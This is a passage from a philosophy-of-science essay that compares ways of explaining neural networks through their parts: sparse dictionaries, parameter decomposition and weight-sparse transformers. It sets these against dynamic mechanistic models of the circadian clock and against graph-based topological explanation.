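where the columns of *D* are the directions, *f*ᵢ is how strongly direction *i* is active, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Training adjusts *E*, *b* and *D* to make

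‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

as small as possible, usually with the length of each direction fixed. The first term is the error, and the second penalises the use of many directions at once. The number λ sets the balance.

The three arrows above add up to zero, so the activity (1, 0) equals *d*₁ and also 2*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty favours the first because its strengths add up to 1 instead of 4. Which features count as present therefore depends partly on the assumption that only a few are present at once.

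In a 2023 study that Rabiza discusses, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for Hebrew text, legal language and DNA sequences. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

The reconstructions leave a lot out. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activity with the output of a dictionary of 16 million directions. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. In a smaller model, GPT-2 Small, reconstructions lowered performance on a task by 10% when the dictionary was trained on data for that task, and by 40% when it was trained on general text. A simple linear formula could predict much of the error from the original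 activity, so the dictionaries were probably missing something systematic. Although GPT-4 is now an old model, this pattern matters for newer ones too.

A larger dictionary can reduce the error, but it takes more computation, and a dictionary for one layer typically already has more parameters than the layer itself. In the limit, it could have one direction for every input, with only one active at a time. The network would then look perfectly decomposable, but the dictionary would only list the inputs. A good decomposition therefore needs few parts in total, as well as few active at a time. Even a perfect dictionary would describe only the network's activity, and we would still need to explain how the weights turn one set of features into the next.

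### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to fill that gap by decomposing the weights themselves. A layer's weights form a matrix *W*, which multiplies the input *x*. They approximate it as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents:

*W* ≈ Σᵢ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ, so that *Wx* ≈ Σᵢ (*v*ᵢ · *x*) *u*ᵢ

Each subcomponent measures the input along one direction, *v*ᵢ, and writes the result along another, *u*ᵢ. For example, if *v* = (1, 0) and *u* = (0, 2), the input (3, 5) gives a reading of 3 and an output of (0, 6).

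There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the researchers train the parts to meet four conditions. The parts should add up to the original weights, and each should be as simple as possible. As few as possible should matter for any one input, and those few should be enough to produce the network's output, no matter which of the others are removed.

The last condition is the most demanding. Suppose that two parts write +5 and −5 along the same direction. Removing both changes nothing, so both seem idle, but removing only one shifts the result by 5. Ruling out such cancellation would require testing every combination of the supposedly idle parts, and 30 parts have more than a billion combinations. An earlier method, from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tested random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search during training for the combinations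 of full or partial removals that do the most damage.

They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Many of the subcomponents had recognisable roles. Those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, which helps explain why single heads are hard to interpret. They traced how subcomponents worked together to choose between "his" and "her" and close brackets, and they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. They also compared the subcomponents with transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret, and they reproduced the model's behaviour better for a given number of active parts.

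The result counts against van Orden's picture, at least for a small model, but it leaves several things unexplained. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, and Bushnaq and colleagues rarely grouped them into larger mechanisms, although they built a method for doing so. Any weights the subcomponents don't capture go into a remainder. The decomposition also needs a separate function to estimate which subcomponents matter for a given input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) treats this function as part of what defines a component, along with the two directions, so a component includes both a piece of the weights and a context-dependent rule for when that piece matters.

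The size of the decomposition is a further limit. The first method of this kind needed a set of matrices as large as the whole model for every component. Simple subcomponents are much smaller, but one needs many of them. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, 2,000 subcomponents take four million numbers, four times as many as the matrix itself. The team announced the work in a forum post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, and called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about, but GPT-3, released in 2020, has about 2,600 times as many weights as the model they decomposed.

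Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and say that without this kind of modularity nobody could decompose a network into separable functional units. Their "modularity" differs from Woodward's, which concerns whether the rule for one part survives changes to the others. Their fourth condition is closer to his because it requires the output to stay the same while other parts change, but it covers only changes to parts the network is not using for that input. If someone removes a part that is in use, later parts may still alter their contributions, as they do in self-repair.

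### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network whose parts are easier to separate, instead of looking for parts in a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

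The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, while holding everything outside the circuit at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a task's circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on that task.

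One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the model, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the quoted text, where its sign determines the closing mark.

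A second circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way. The test is impressive because the researchers derived the prediction from the parts and checked it on the whole model.

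Even in these models, the researchers had to interpret circuits by hand. They chose three that looked simple, and each took about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and looks for a description of each weight. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers had one, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

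But the method explains networks built specifically to be interpretable. Gao and colleagues describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. As the lobster simulations showed, very different circuits can produce the same rhythm, so a sparse model that closes quotation marks may do it differently from an ordinary one. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with extra layers that translate the activity of each into that of the other, but they call those results preliminary.

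### Different methods, different parts

The three methods would give three different lists of parts for the same behaviour: directions of activity, pieces of weight matrices, and the neurons and connections of a specially trained network. This need not be a problem, since in cell biology the divisions into reactions and into compartments eventually supported each other. *Weights Read and Write Features* attempts a similar match by describing pieces of the weights in terms of the features they read and write.

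More worryingly, a single method can give different parts depending on how researchers apply it. If they make a dictionary larger, a direction for cats may split into directions for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. Researchers choose the size, and the method includes no way to determine which size is right. The parts also depend on the training data. Dictionaries trained on general text usually lack a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chat conversations have one.

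Two explanations can even contradict each other. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that researchers should stop expecting to find one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them are the real parts of an animal. They can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event in a larger mechanism or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. Williams and colleagues think the same is true of networks, where the best decomposition may depend on whether someone wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. They would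 judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

This explains the cat example well, because the single direction and the three narrower ones are compatible, much as "cat" and "Siamese" are, and each is useful for different questions. It works less well for a related problem called feature absorption, where a direction seems to represent words that begin with "e" but stays inactive for "elephant" because the direction for elephants covers that case instead. Anyone who used the first direction to find every word beginning with "e" would miss some, and the simple label would be inaccurate whatever the purpose.

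Nor can the reply make both of the contradictory explanations true. If they disagree about what the network computes at some step, at least one is wrong about that step, and researchers need an experiment that tells them apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer criteria for choosing between explanations, among them simplicity and success on new data. They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would increase

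log(accuracy) − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. This rules out explanations that someone could easily patch, but several quite different explanations might each pass, just as a mountain range can have many peaks. So the criterion does not by itself support their claim that each network has only one ideal explanation.

Williams and colleagues can keep the idea that networks have parts, but they have to give up the stronger claim that the right parts already exist and only need to be found. Their position fits Woodward's view that modularity belongs to descriptions. It still rules out some divisions, since dividing a network into arbitrary blocks of weights wouldn't help anyone predict or change its behaviour. However, researchers might need a new set of parts for every task. Understanding how a model closes quotation marks would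 then be little help in understanding anything else it does, and the model as a whole would be almost as hard to understand as one without parts. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. When Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's nodes on ordinary code, some kept exactly the same meaning and others did not.

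## Dynamic mechanistic explanation: parts whose work depends on the whole

Researchers who look for better parts in a neural network usually hope for parts that do the same job in every context. They can instead accept that what a part does may depend heavily on the rest of the system, and still explain the system through its parts by describing that dependence with a mathematical model. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2012), in *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, call this a dynamic mechanistic explanation.

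Researchers begin as in any mechanistic explanation, by decomposing the system into parts and operations. They then recompose it as a set of equations and calculate how the parts behave together over time. The equations count as mechanistic only if they have variables or terms that correspond to properties of the parts and operations, such as the amount of a protein or the speed of a reaction. Some dynamical models, such as the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of rhythmic finger movements, have no such variables or terms.

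The equations matter because some systems are too hard to follow in one's head. We can trace Woodward's page-turning contraption step by step, since each step sets off the next. A heating system with a thermostat is harder to trace because the furnace responds late, so the room gets warmer than the target, then cooler, then warmer again. In feedback loops generally, such swings may die away or continue, depending on how long the delays are and how strongly each part responds, and a diagram of the parts doesn't show the delays or the strength of the responses.

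### A gene that switches itself off

Bechtel and Abrahamsen's main example is the circadian clock, which gives most living things a daily rhythm even without cues from outside. In 1729, Jean-Jacques de Mairan reported that plants in a dark cupboard still opened and closed their leaves on a regular cycle, as Bechtel recounts in *Mechanists Must be Holists Too!* In 1971, Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer found the first part of the mechanism, a fruit fly gene they named *period*, or *per*. Different mutations in this gene gave flies a short daily cycle, a long one or none.

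A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA, from which it makes a protein. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash showed that the amounts of *per* messenger RNA and of its protein, PER, rise and fall daily, with the protein about eight hours behind. They proposed a feedback loop. When the nucleus contains little PER, the cell copies the gene freely and PER builds up outside the nucleus. PER then enters the nucleus and somehow slows the copying. As the PER there breaks down, copying speeds up again.

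Thinking through this loop makes a daily rhythm plausible, but many systems that oscillate at first soon settle into a steady state. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that only a calculation can show whether this one would.

An older model shows how easily people get this wrong. In 1965 Brian Goodwin wrote equations for a similar loop with three quantities: a messenger RNA, a protein, and a repressor that the protein helps to produce. Each decays at a rate proportional to its amount. How sharply the repressor shuts down the gene depends on a number *n*, roughly how many repressor molecules must act together. Goodwin concluded from simulations that an *n* of 2 or 3 could produce lasting oscillations. Three years later J. S. Griffith found that *n* had to be about nine or more, a value biologists considered unrealistic.

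For an oscillation to last, the effect of a small rise in the messenger RNA must come back around the loop at full size and at the right moment. Repression turns a rise into a fall, which amounts to a delay of half a cycle, so the three steps together must add the other half. If the three substances decay at the same rate, each step adds a sixth of a cycle. A step of this kind with this delay also halves the relative size of the swing, so three steps reduce it to an eighth. The repression must therefore magnify relative changes more than eightfold. It can magnify them at most *n* times, so *n* must be greater than eight.

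Later modellers obtained oscillations with a realistic *n* by assuming that the machinery that breaks down each molecule has a maximum rate. The diagram of the loop is the same in both versions, but one oscillates and the other settles.

### Goldbeter's model

Goldbeter (1995), in *A model for circadian oscillations in the Drosophila period protein (PER)*, adapted this approach to the fly's clock. The model has five quantities: the messenger RNA, three forms of PER outside the nucleus, and PER inside the nucleus. The first equation gives the rate of change of the messenger RNA, *M*:

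d*M*/d*t* = *v*ₛ *K*ⁿ/(*K*ⁿ + *P*ⁿ) − *v*ₘ *M*/(*K*ₘ + *M*)

The first term is the rate at which the cell produces messenger RNA. This rate is at its maximum, *v*ₛ, when the nucleus contains no PER, and the fraction reduces it as nuclear PER, *P*, increases. When *P* equals the threshold *K*, production is half its maximum. The exponent *n* sets how abrupt the change is. If *n* is 4, production falls from 94% of its maximum to 6% as *P* rises from half the threshold to twice the threshold. If *n* is 1, it falls only from 67% to 33%.

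The second term is the rate at which messenger RNA breaks down. While *M* is small compared with *K*ₘ, doubling the amount of messenger RNA roughly doubles this rate. As *M* grows, the rate levels off towards a maximum, *v*ₘ, because the enzymes that break down the RNA are almost fully occupied.

The other four equations describe the protein, PER. The cell makes PER at a rate proportional to *M*. Enzymes attach phosphate groups to it in two steps and can also remove them. PER with both groups either breaks down or moves into the nucleus, and it can move out again. Goldbeter concluded that the phosphate steps help the loop oscillate by adding delay. Every term stands for an operation that a biochemist could in principle measure or block.

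For some values of the constants, the model quickly settles into a steady state. For others, it oscillates with a period of about 24 hours, and the messenger RNA peaks before the protein, as in real flies. A plot of the messenger RNA against the protein traces a closed loop, and amounts that start elsewhere spiral onto it. This loop is called a limit cycle. It resembles the basin of attraction that Dupré used to explain the spindle, except that the system circles forever instead of coming to rest at one point.

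Goldbeter then varied the maximum rate at which PER breaks down before entering the nucleus. Between two critical values of this rate, the model oscillated, with periods from 19.3 to 64 hours. He suggested that mutations in *per* might lengthen or shorten the fly's day in a similar way. Localization stops being useful here because the length of the day depends on all the rates together, even though changing the speed of one operation changes it.

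The model succeeded even though its list of parts was incomplete. PER lacks the region needed to bind to DNA, so it could not directly do what the first equation describes. It turned out to act through other proteins, including CLOCK. By 2005, researchers on the mammalian clock had described at least three interlocking feedback loops. Goldbeter also had no measured values for the constants, only a range that biologists found plausible. Bechtel accepts that such a model shows only how a mechanism could work. He considers this valuable even when researchers think they have found the real parts, because finding the parts does not show that they can produce the rhythm.

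### Clock cells that need one another

The main clock in mammals is the suprachiasmatic nucleus, or SCN, a pair of clusters in the brain, each with about 10,000 neurons in mice. In 1995, David Welsh and colleagues separated SCN neurons and found that they cycled independently, with periods from 21.25 to 26.25 hours. A mouse's daily activity is far more regular, so the cells must coordinate. They appear to coordinate largely by releasing and detecting a signalling molecule called VIP.

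Didier Gonze and colleagues modelled the coordination in 2005 with 1,000 cells, each of which follows a version of Goodwin's equations. They extended the first equation for each cell *i*:

d*X*ᵢ/d*t* = production − breakdown + effect of *KF*

Production and breakdown are the same as for a cell on its own. *F* is the average amount of VIP across all the cells, and *K* sets how strongly it acts. The cells' periods varied with a standard deviation of 1.17 hours when *K* was 0, but all the cells were synchronized when *K* was 0.5.

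A lone cell in this model already has a rhythm, and the other cells only adjust its timing. Liu, Welsh and colleagues found that other cells can also sustain a rhythm that a cell cannot keep up alone (*Intercellular Coupling Confers Robustness against Mutations in the SCN Circadian Clock Network*, 2007). They bred mice that lacked particular clock genes and produced a glowing version of the protein PER2, so the tissue's brightness followed its clock. They recorded slices of the SCN, in which the neurons remain connected, and separated neurons spread out in a dish, which they imaged every half hour for six or seven days.

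| Missing gene | Separated neurons with a detectable rhythm | Slice of SCN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106 of 165 (64%) | Sustained rhythm |
| *Cry2* | 136 of 162 (84%) | Sustained rhythm, longer period |
| *Per1* | 12 of 125 (10%) | Sustained rhythm, normal period |
| *Cry1* | 7 of 118 (6%) | Sustained rhythm, shorter period |

Slices without *Per1* or *Cry1* kept their rhythms, and so did the running-wheel activity of mice with these mutations. But most of the separated neurons had no rhythm, and none of those without *Per1* or *Cry1* kept a rhythm for the whole recording.

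Separating neurons may itself do some harm, since a third of the normal ones had no detectable rhythm. But the procedure alone cannot explain the difference, because all the cell types went through it and the neurons without *Cry2* did better than normal ones. A sturdier internal clock in SCN neurons than in other cells would not explain the results either, because the separated neurons should then have kept their rhythms too. SCN neurons did glow nearly seven times as brightly as connective-tissue cells, which suggests that they contain much more PER2. Lung tissue from the same mutants also had weak rhythms or none, so the cells have to influence one another's clocks and not just be surrounded by other cells.

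Coupling could not restore a rhythm in slices that lacked both *Cry1* and *Cry2*, and Liu and colleagues think the weak, intermittent rhythms of a few mutant cells give the network something to reinforce. They tested the idea in a simulation of 100 cells, with enough random variation to disrupt each cell's clock. When activity of the *Per* gene in one cell promoted its activity in nearby cells, a stable rhythm returned. The researchers chose a simple form of coupling, so the simulation shows that coupling can restore the rhythm but not how real cells do it. *Emergence of Noise-Induced Oscillations in the Central Circadian Pacemaker* describes a more extreme case. In SCN tissue from mice without the gene *Bmal1*, coupling and random fluctuations can generate irregular rhythms even though no cell has a working clock of its own.

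A geneticist who tested only whole mice would conclude that the daily rhythm does not need *Per1*, while one who tested only separated neurons would conclude that it does. Each would be right about the system tested, because whether a neuron without *Per1* can keep time depends on which other cells it is connected to.

The same experiment on a different gene can leave the cause uncertain. Slices without the gene *Clock* also have almost normal rhythms, and *NPAS2 Compensates for Loss of CLOCK in Peripheral Circadian Oscillators* considers two explanations that both fit this result. A related protein, NPAS2, might take CLOCK's place, which would be redundancy, or coupling between cells might make up for the loss, which would be distributed robustness.

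### Brain regions that change what they do

Bechtel applies the same thinking to the brain in his 2012 chapter on localized cognitive operations. One of his examples is MT, a region of the visual cortex. Experiments that damage, record from or stimulate MT all indicate that it helps detect motion, and Bechtel accepts this localization. But he treats it as a first step, after which researchers need to find out how activity elsewhere changes MT's contribution. For instance, neurons in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, can fire in two rhythms. At 10 cycles per second they pass information to and from the cortex, and at 6 they drive the cortex into the patterns of drowsiness and early sleep. Bechtel thinks such rhythms affect how MT processes motion.

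Critics of localization argue that brain regions have no fixed operations, because imaging results vary a great deal even when people repeat the same task. Bechtel replies that this variation may have identifiable causes. In a 2007 study by Michael Fox and colleagues, people pressed a button in a brain scanner. Ongoing fluctuations in the motor areas explained much of the variation in both the brain's measured response and how hard people pressed.

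This substantially revises the idea of a part. Simon's rooms are nearly independent in the short run, but a brain region on Bechtel's account responds continuously to signals from many others. It need not have a fixed place in a sequence of steps, and its operation can vary considerably. Bechtel still thinks that regions specialise, because their neurons connect more densely with one another than with neurons elsewhere, as is typical in small-world networks. Researchers can therefore still say which region contributes what.

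He also points out that parts can lose their independence over time. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. They passed some of their genes to the cell's nucleus and now depend on proteins the cell makes. They can no longer live alone, but they are still parts of the cell.

### Whether these are still parts

If what a region does changes with activity everywhere else, "the operation of MT" may not refer to any one thing. Silberstein raised this kind of problem for mechanistic explanation in general. In *Mechanists Must be Holists Too!*, Bechtel concedes that such critics were often right that parts of an organism behave differently outside it. In his view, they lacked a way to turn this observation into an explanation, and mathematical models now provide one. Gonze and colleagues kept the equations for a single cell and added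 a term for the influence of the other cells. They did not need to treat the whole SCN as a separate, higher-level cause acting on its cells.

A model by Pulin Gong and Cees van Leeuwen, which Bechtel uses for another purpose, shows what can stay fixed when a part's behaviour changes. A unit with activity *x* would on its own move next to *f*(*x*) = 1 − 1.7*x*². When it is connected to others,

next *x* = (1 − ε) *f*(*x*) + ε × (average of *f* over its neighbours)

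where ε, which they set to 0.5, is the strength of the influence. A unit at 0.2 would move to 0.93 on its own. If all its neighbours are at 0.9, it moves to 0.28 instead. As with Woodward's match, a single rule covers both cases.

This answers the objection only if the other parts affect what a part does without changing the rule it follows. If connecting a neuron to its neighbours also rewired the genes inside it, as in Greenspan's imaginary network, the equations for a lone neuron would no longer apply. The clock models assume that this does not happen, and some evidence supports the way they add the influence of other cells. In a later model by Marc Hafner and colleagues, the signal passes from a receptor on the cell through two proteins, PKA and CREB, a route that earlier experiments had shown activates *Per* and *Cry*. The added term therefore stands for an operation that researchers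 can study separately.

The influence of the other parts also has to be simple enough to describe. It is simple in the model by Gonze and colleagues because each cell responds only to an average over all the cells, not to the separate states of the other 999.

Bechtel's reply is less convincing for the brain. Researchers can separate clock neurons and record how each behaves alone, but they cannot take MT out of the brain and watch it detect motion. Bechtel also gives no equations for how other regions affect MT, so a defender of localization could explain away any unexpected result by saying that another region must have changed what MT does. Equations that predicted the change in advance would rule out this excuse.

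It is also hard to say where the clock ends. A genome-wide search found more than 200 genes, besides the known clock genes, that affect the clock's period or the strength of its rhythm. Some clock proteins also respond to the cell's energy supply. Bechtel accepts that scientists partly decide what to count as the clock. In *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen treat the study of isolated neurons as a first approximation, which researchers must revise as they learn how the SCN interacts with the rest of the body. This is sensible, but the mechanism could keep growing, as it could in Kohler's defence of localization. Here it could grow to include most of the animal. The clock models avoid this problem because even a model of one cell yields testable predictions about that cell.

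### What the equations would describe in a neural network

Clock researchers knew some of the parts and had to work out the equations. For a neural network, the exact equations are known from the start, but researchers still lack a much smaller set of variables that stand for identified parts, with equations for how those parts affect one another. The variables could be the strengths of particular features, the outputs of attention heads or the activity of whole circuits. The new equations could describe changes over three kinds of time.

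The first is the passage from layer to layer. If *a*ᵢ is the activity of part *i*, a simple equation would be

*a*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ(input, activities of parts in earlier layers)

Researchers could estimate *g*ᵢ by changing the earlier parts and recording the effect on *a*ᵢ. They could also adapt the experiment by Liu and colleagues by testing a part once with the rest of the network intact and once with the other parts held at their average activity. If the part contributed only in the intact network, testing parts in isolation would not reveal its contribution. But a transformer runs through its layers once, in one direction, so no part receives its own output back during that pass. The pass therefore lacks the feedback that makes the circadian clock so hard to follow, although it is still nonlinear.

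Feedback does appear when a language model generates text, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Here the equations would describe how the parts change from token to token. They might explain, for example, why a model gets stuck repeating a phrase. Some attention heads copy from earlier text, and each repetition gives them another example to copy, which can make the next repetition more likely.

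Training is also full of feedback, since the change in each weight depends on errors that all the weights produce together. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, and should give back the input unchanged. The product *ab* should therefore be 1. If training reduces half the squared error in small steps, for an input of 1,

d*a*/d*t* = *b*(1 − *ab*) and d*b*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *ab*)

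The weights *a* and *b* each follow a simple rule, but if we hold either one at zero, the other never changes, however large the error. If both start at 0.01, their product stays below 1% of its target for the first 2.3 units of time and then rises to 99% over the next 4.6.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) analysed training in this way while tracking identified circuits. They trained small transformers on sequences of labelled images, each followed by an image to label. A network can solve this task by comparing the last image with the examples in the sequence, which is called in-context learning, or by using what its weights have stored about each image. Networks often learn the first strategy and later lose it. The researchers found that a hybrid strategy replaced it, in which the network uses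 stored knowledge of the image but depends on the correct label appearing in the sequence.

The two strategies compete but share some circuits. In this setup, in-context learning could not develop quickly without the slower growth of the strategy that later replaced it. Singh and colleagues' minimal mathematical model of this competition and cooperation reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning. They then used the model to find a training setup in which in-context learning emerged and lasted. This is better evidence for the model than its fit to the original training runs, because they used the model to choose a change to the networks and the change worked.

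The study comes close to what Bechtel and Abrahamsen ask for, because it combines experiments on circuits with equations for how the strategies develop together. But the equations are a simplified model of training that doesn't describe every weight, and the networks are far smaller than the ones people use. The equations explain why a network comes to rely on one strategy and then another. To explain how a trained network reaches a particular answer, researchers would still need equations for what its parts do from layer to layer or from token to token.

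## Topological explanation: deriving behaviour from the pattern of connections

A topological explanation derives a system's behaviour from the pattern of connections among its parts, and often treats the parts as interchangeable. It requires much less knowledge of what each part does than a dynamic mechanistic explanation, whose equations can't be written without that knowledge. It might therefore explain a system even if nobody can assign a separate operation to any one part.

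### Measuring a pattern

Researchers represent the pattern of connections as a graph, a set of points called nodes with lines called edges between some of them. The nodes might stand for people, neurons or species, and the edges for friendships, synapses or one species eating another. A graph shows only which nodes share an edge, so the position of a node on the page means nothing.

Suppose A, B and C are friends with one another, and so are D, E and F. The only friendship between the two groups is between C and D. The graph is two triangles joined by a single edge.

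The path length between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest route between them. It is 1 for the seven pairs of friends, 2 for four pairs such as A and D, and 3 for four pairs such as A and E. The average over all 15 pairs is (7 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 4 × 3) / 15 = 1.8.

A node's clustering is the fraction of possible edges among its neighbours that exist. A has two neighbours, B and C, who are friends, so A's clustering is 1. C has three neighbours, and only one of the three possible friendships among them exists, so C's clustering is 1/3. The average clustering of the six people is 0.78.

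The betweenness of an edge is the fraction of all shortest paths that use it. Every path from one triangle to the other uses the edge between C and D, so that edge is on 3 × 3 = 9 of the 15 shortest paths, and its betweenness is 0.6. The edge between A and B is on only one. If A and B stop talking, they can still exchange news through C, but if C and D stop talking, no news passes between the triangles. We can work this out knowing only which of the six people talk to each other.

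### How a few shortcuts spread a disease

Watts and Strogatz's *Collective dynamics of ‘small-world’ networks* showed in 1998 how much a small change in a pattern of connections can matter. They started with a ring of nodes, each joined by edges to its nearest neighbours. They then moved one end of each edge, with probability *p*, to a node chosen at random. The ring stays the same when *p* is 0 and becomes a random graph when *p* is 1.

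One of their rings had 1,000 nodes with ten edges each. The average path length in such a ring is about 50 and the average clustering is about 0.67, compared with about 3 and 0.01 in a random graph of the same size. While *p* is still very small, increasing it makes the path length drop steeply but hardly changes the clustering.

This happens because a single shortcut brings many people closer together but affects the clustering of only a few. Two people on opposite sides of the ring are 100 steps apart. If we redirect an edge to join them, they are one step apart, and the neighbours of one are at most three steps from the neighbours of the other, instead of 98 or more. Their neighbours' neighbours also get closer, and so on. Yet even in a ring of 20 people with four edges each, redirecting one edge across the ring can leave the average clustering at 0.48, down from 0.5.

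Watts and Strogatz called graphs with high clustering and short paths small-world networks, and found three real examples. In a graph of 225,226 film actors, with an edge between any two who had appeared in the same film, the average path length was only 3.65. The nervous system of a small roundworm had an average path length of 2.65, close to the 2.25 of a comparable random graph, but its clustering was 0.28, compared with 0.05 for the random graph. The third network was the power grid of the western United States.

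They then simulated a disease. One infected person enters a healthy population, is ill for one unit of time while infecting each healthy neighbour with probability *r*, and then dies or becomes immune. As the researchers added the first few shortcuts, the value of *r* at which the disease reached half the population fell rapidly. For a disease infectious enough to reach everyone regardless of the shortcuts, the time it took to spread fell in much the same way as the average path length. People would hardly notice the change that made them more vulnerable, because their circles of friends would look almost the same.

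Watts told Physics Today (1998) that the small-world effect does not depend on what the nodes and connections are, as long as the network is locally ordered and has a small fraction of shortcuts. That generality is the appeal of topological explanation. But the simulation still needed a rule for how the disease is passed on. The pattern of connections explains why the same disease spreads faster in one population than in another, but not why measles spreads faster than leprosy in the same population.

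### Systems too entangled to divide

Rathkopf (2015), in *Network representation and complex systems*, argues that topological explanations are especially useful for non-decomposable systems, where the behaviour of any part, even over a short time, depends on many other individual parts.

Rathkopf's main example is a population during an epidemic. Dividing it into individuals defeats the purpose of decomposition, which was to avoid following every one of them. Dividing it into healthy, infected and recovered people doesn't produce independent groups, since anyone who leaves one immediately joins another. Dividing it into circles of friends doesn't help either, according to Rathkopf, because the risk to each circle depends on whom its members know outside it.

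Graph measures can also simplify such a system by condensing all its connections into a few numbers. Rathkopf describes a study of traffic in San Francisco and Boston by Pu Wang and colleagues. They predicted the traffic on a stretch of road better when they considered its place in the road network as well as the demand for the places it leads to. They measured its place by its betweenness, which is a property of a single stretch of road but has to be calculated from the whole map.

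Rathkopf also proposes a test for whether a variable captures a pattern of interaction. We hold fixed the number of nodes, the number of interactions per node and the way each interaction works. If the variable can still take different values, it is a "pattern variable". For example, six people with two friends each might form a ring or two separate triangles. A disease that always passes between friends would reach all six people in the ring but only three in the triangles. Clustering passes the test because it is 0 in the ring and 1 in the triangles, whereas the average number of friends is 2 in both and so fails.

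Rathkopf draws what he calls a "hard line" between this strategy and mechanistic explanation. He thinks mechanistic explanation requires near-decomposability, the condition Simon illustrated with his insulated rooms. He accepts that mechanistic knowledge often helps in drawing the graph. For instance, epidemiologists have to know how a virus travels to decide whether sharing a bus counts as a contact. But he argues that explaining how each person catches the disease does not explain the course of the epidemic.

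He dismisses circles of friends too quickly, though. Suppose two villages of 100 people have many friendships inside each and only one between them. Once the disease is in a village, its spread there over the next few days depends almost entirely on that village. This is close to Simon's example of two rooms separated by a well-insulated wall. Whether a population is nearly decomposable therefore depends on its graph, and measures such as path length apply in either case. So if a graph measure explains a system's behaviour, that is no evidence that the system cannot be decomposed.

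### Hubs and the loss of species

Huneman (2010) named topological explanation in *Topological explanations and robustness in biological sciences*. He defines it as showing that a behaviour follows from the system's topological properties, in which he includes the properties of graphs.

Huneman's main example is an ecological community that stays stable when species die out. Suppose it has two hubs (species with links to many others) and 464 species with few links. If every species is equally likely to die out, the first to do so is 232 times as likely to be one of the 464 as a hub. Most single extinctions will therefore leave most of the links in place. To derive this, ecologists need to know how the links are distributed, but not which species are predators and which are parasites.

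The same pattern is a weakness if the losses are not random. Brigandt, Green and O'Malley, in *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation*, point out that networks with a few hubs are vulnerable to attacks on those hubs. Their example is HIV, which attacks the immune system's CD4+ T cells. These cells are at the centre of a network of signals between immune cells, so damage to them disrupts much of the network.

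Huneman contrasts topological explanation with mechanistic explanation, which traces how one event leads to another. A topological explanation derives behaviour from a pattern of links, and the derivation does not depend on the order in which anything happens. But he also describes a continuum between the two, and shows how they can work together. To explain why the community has hubs, an ecologist may need a mechanism, such as a process that makes species with many links more likely to gain new ones.

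Leaving out the order of events discards useful information. Brigandt and colleagues report the criticism that biological graphs are static, because they combine all measured interactions, though these may not all happen at the same time or place. Some protein hubs, which biologists call party hubs, interact with many partners at once, while others, called date hubs, interact with only a few at a time. The two can look identical in a graph, even though losing a party hub would disrupt many interactions at once and losing a date hub might not.

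### Whether a pattern can be part of a mechanism

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel take a middle position in a 2013 paper. They argue that a mechanistic explanation can account for a system's behaviour through its abstract organisation, leaving out most details of the parts.

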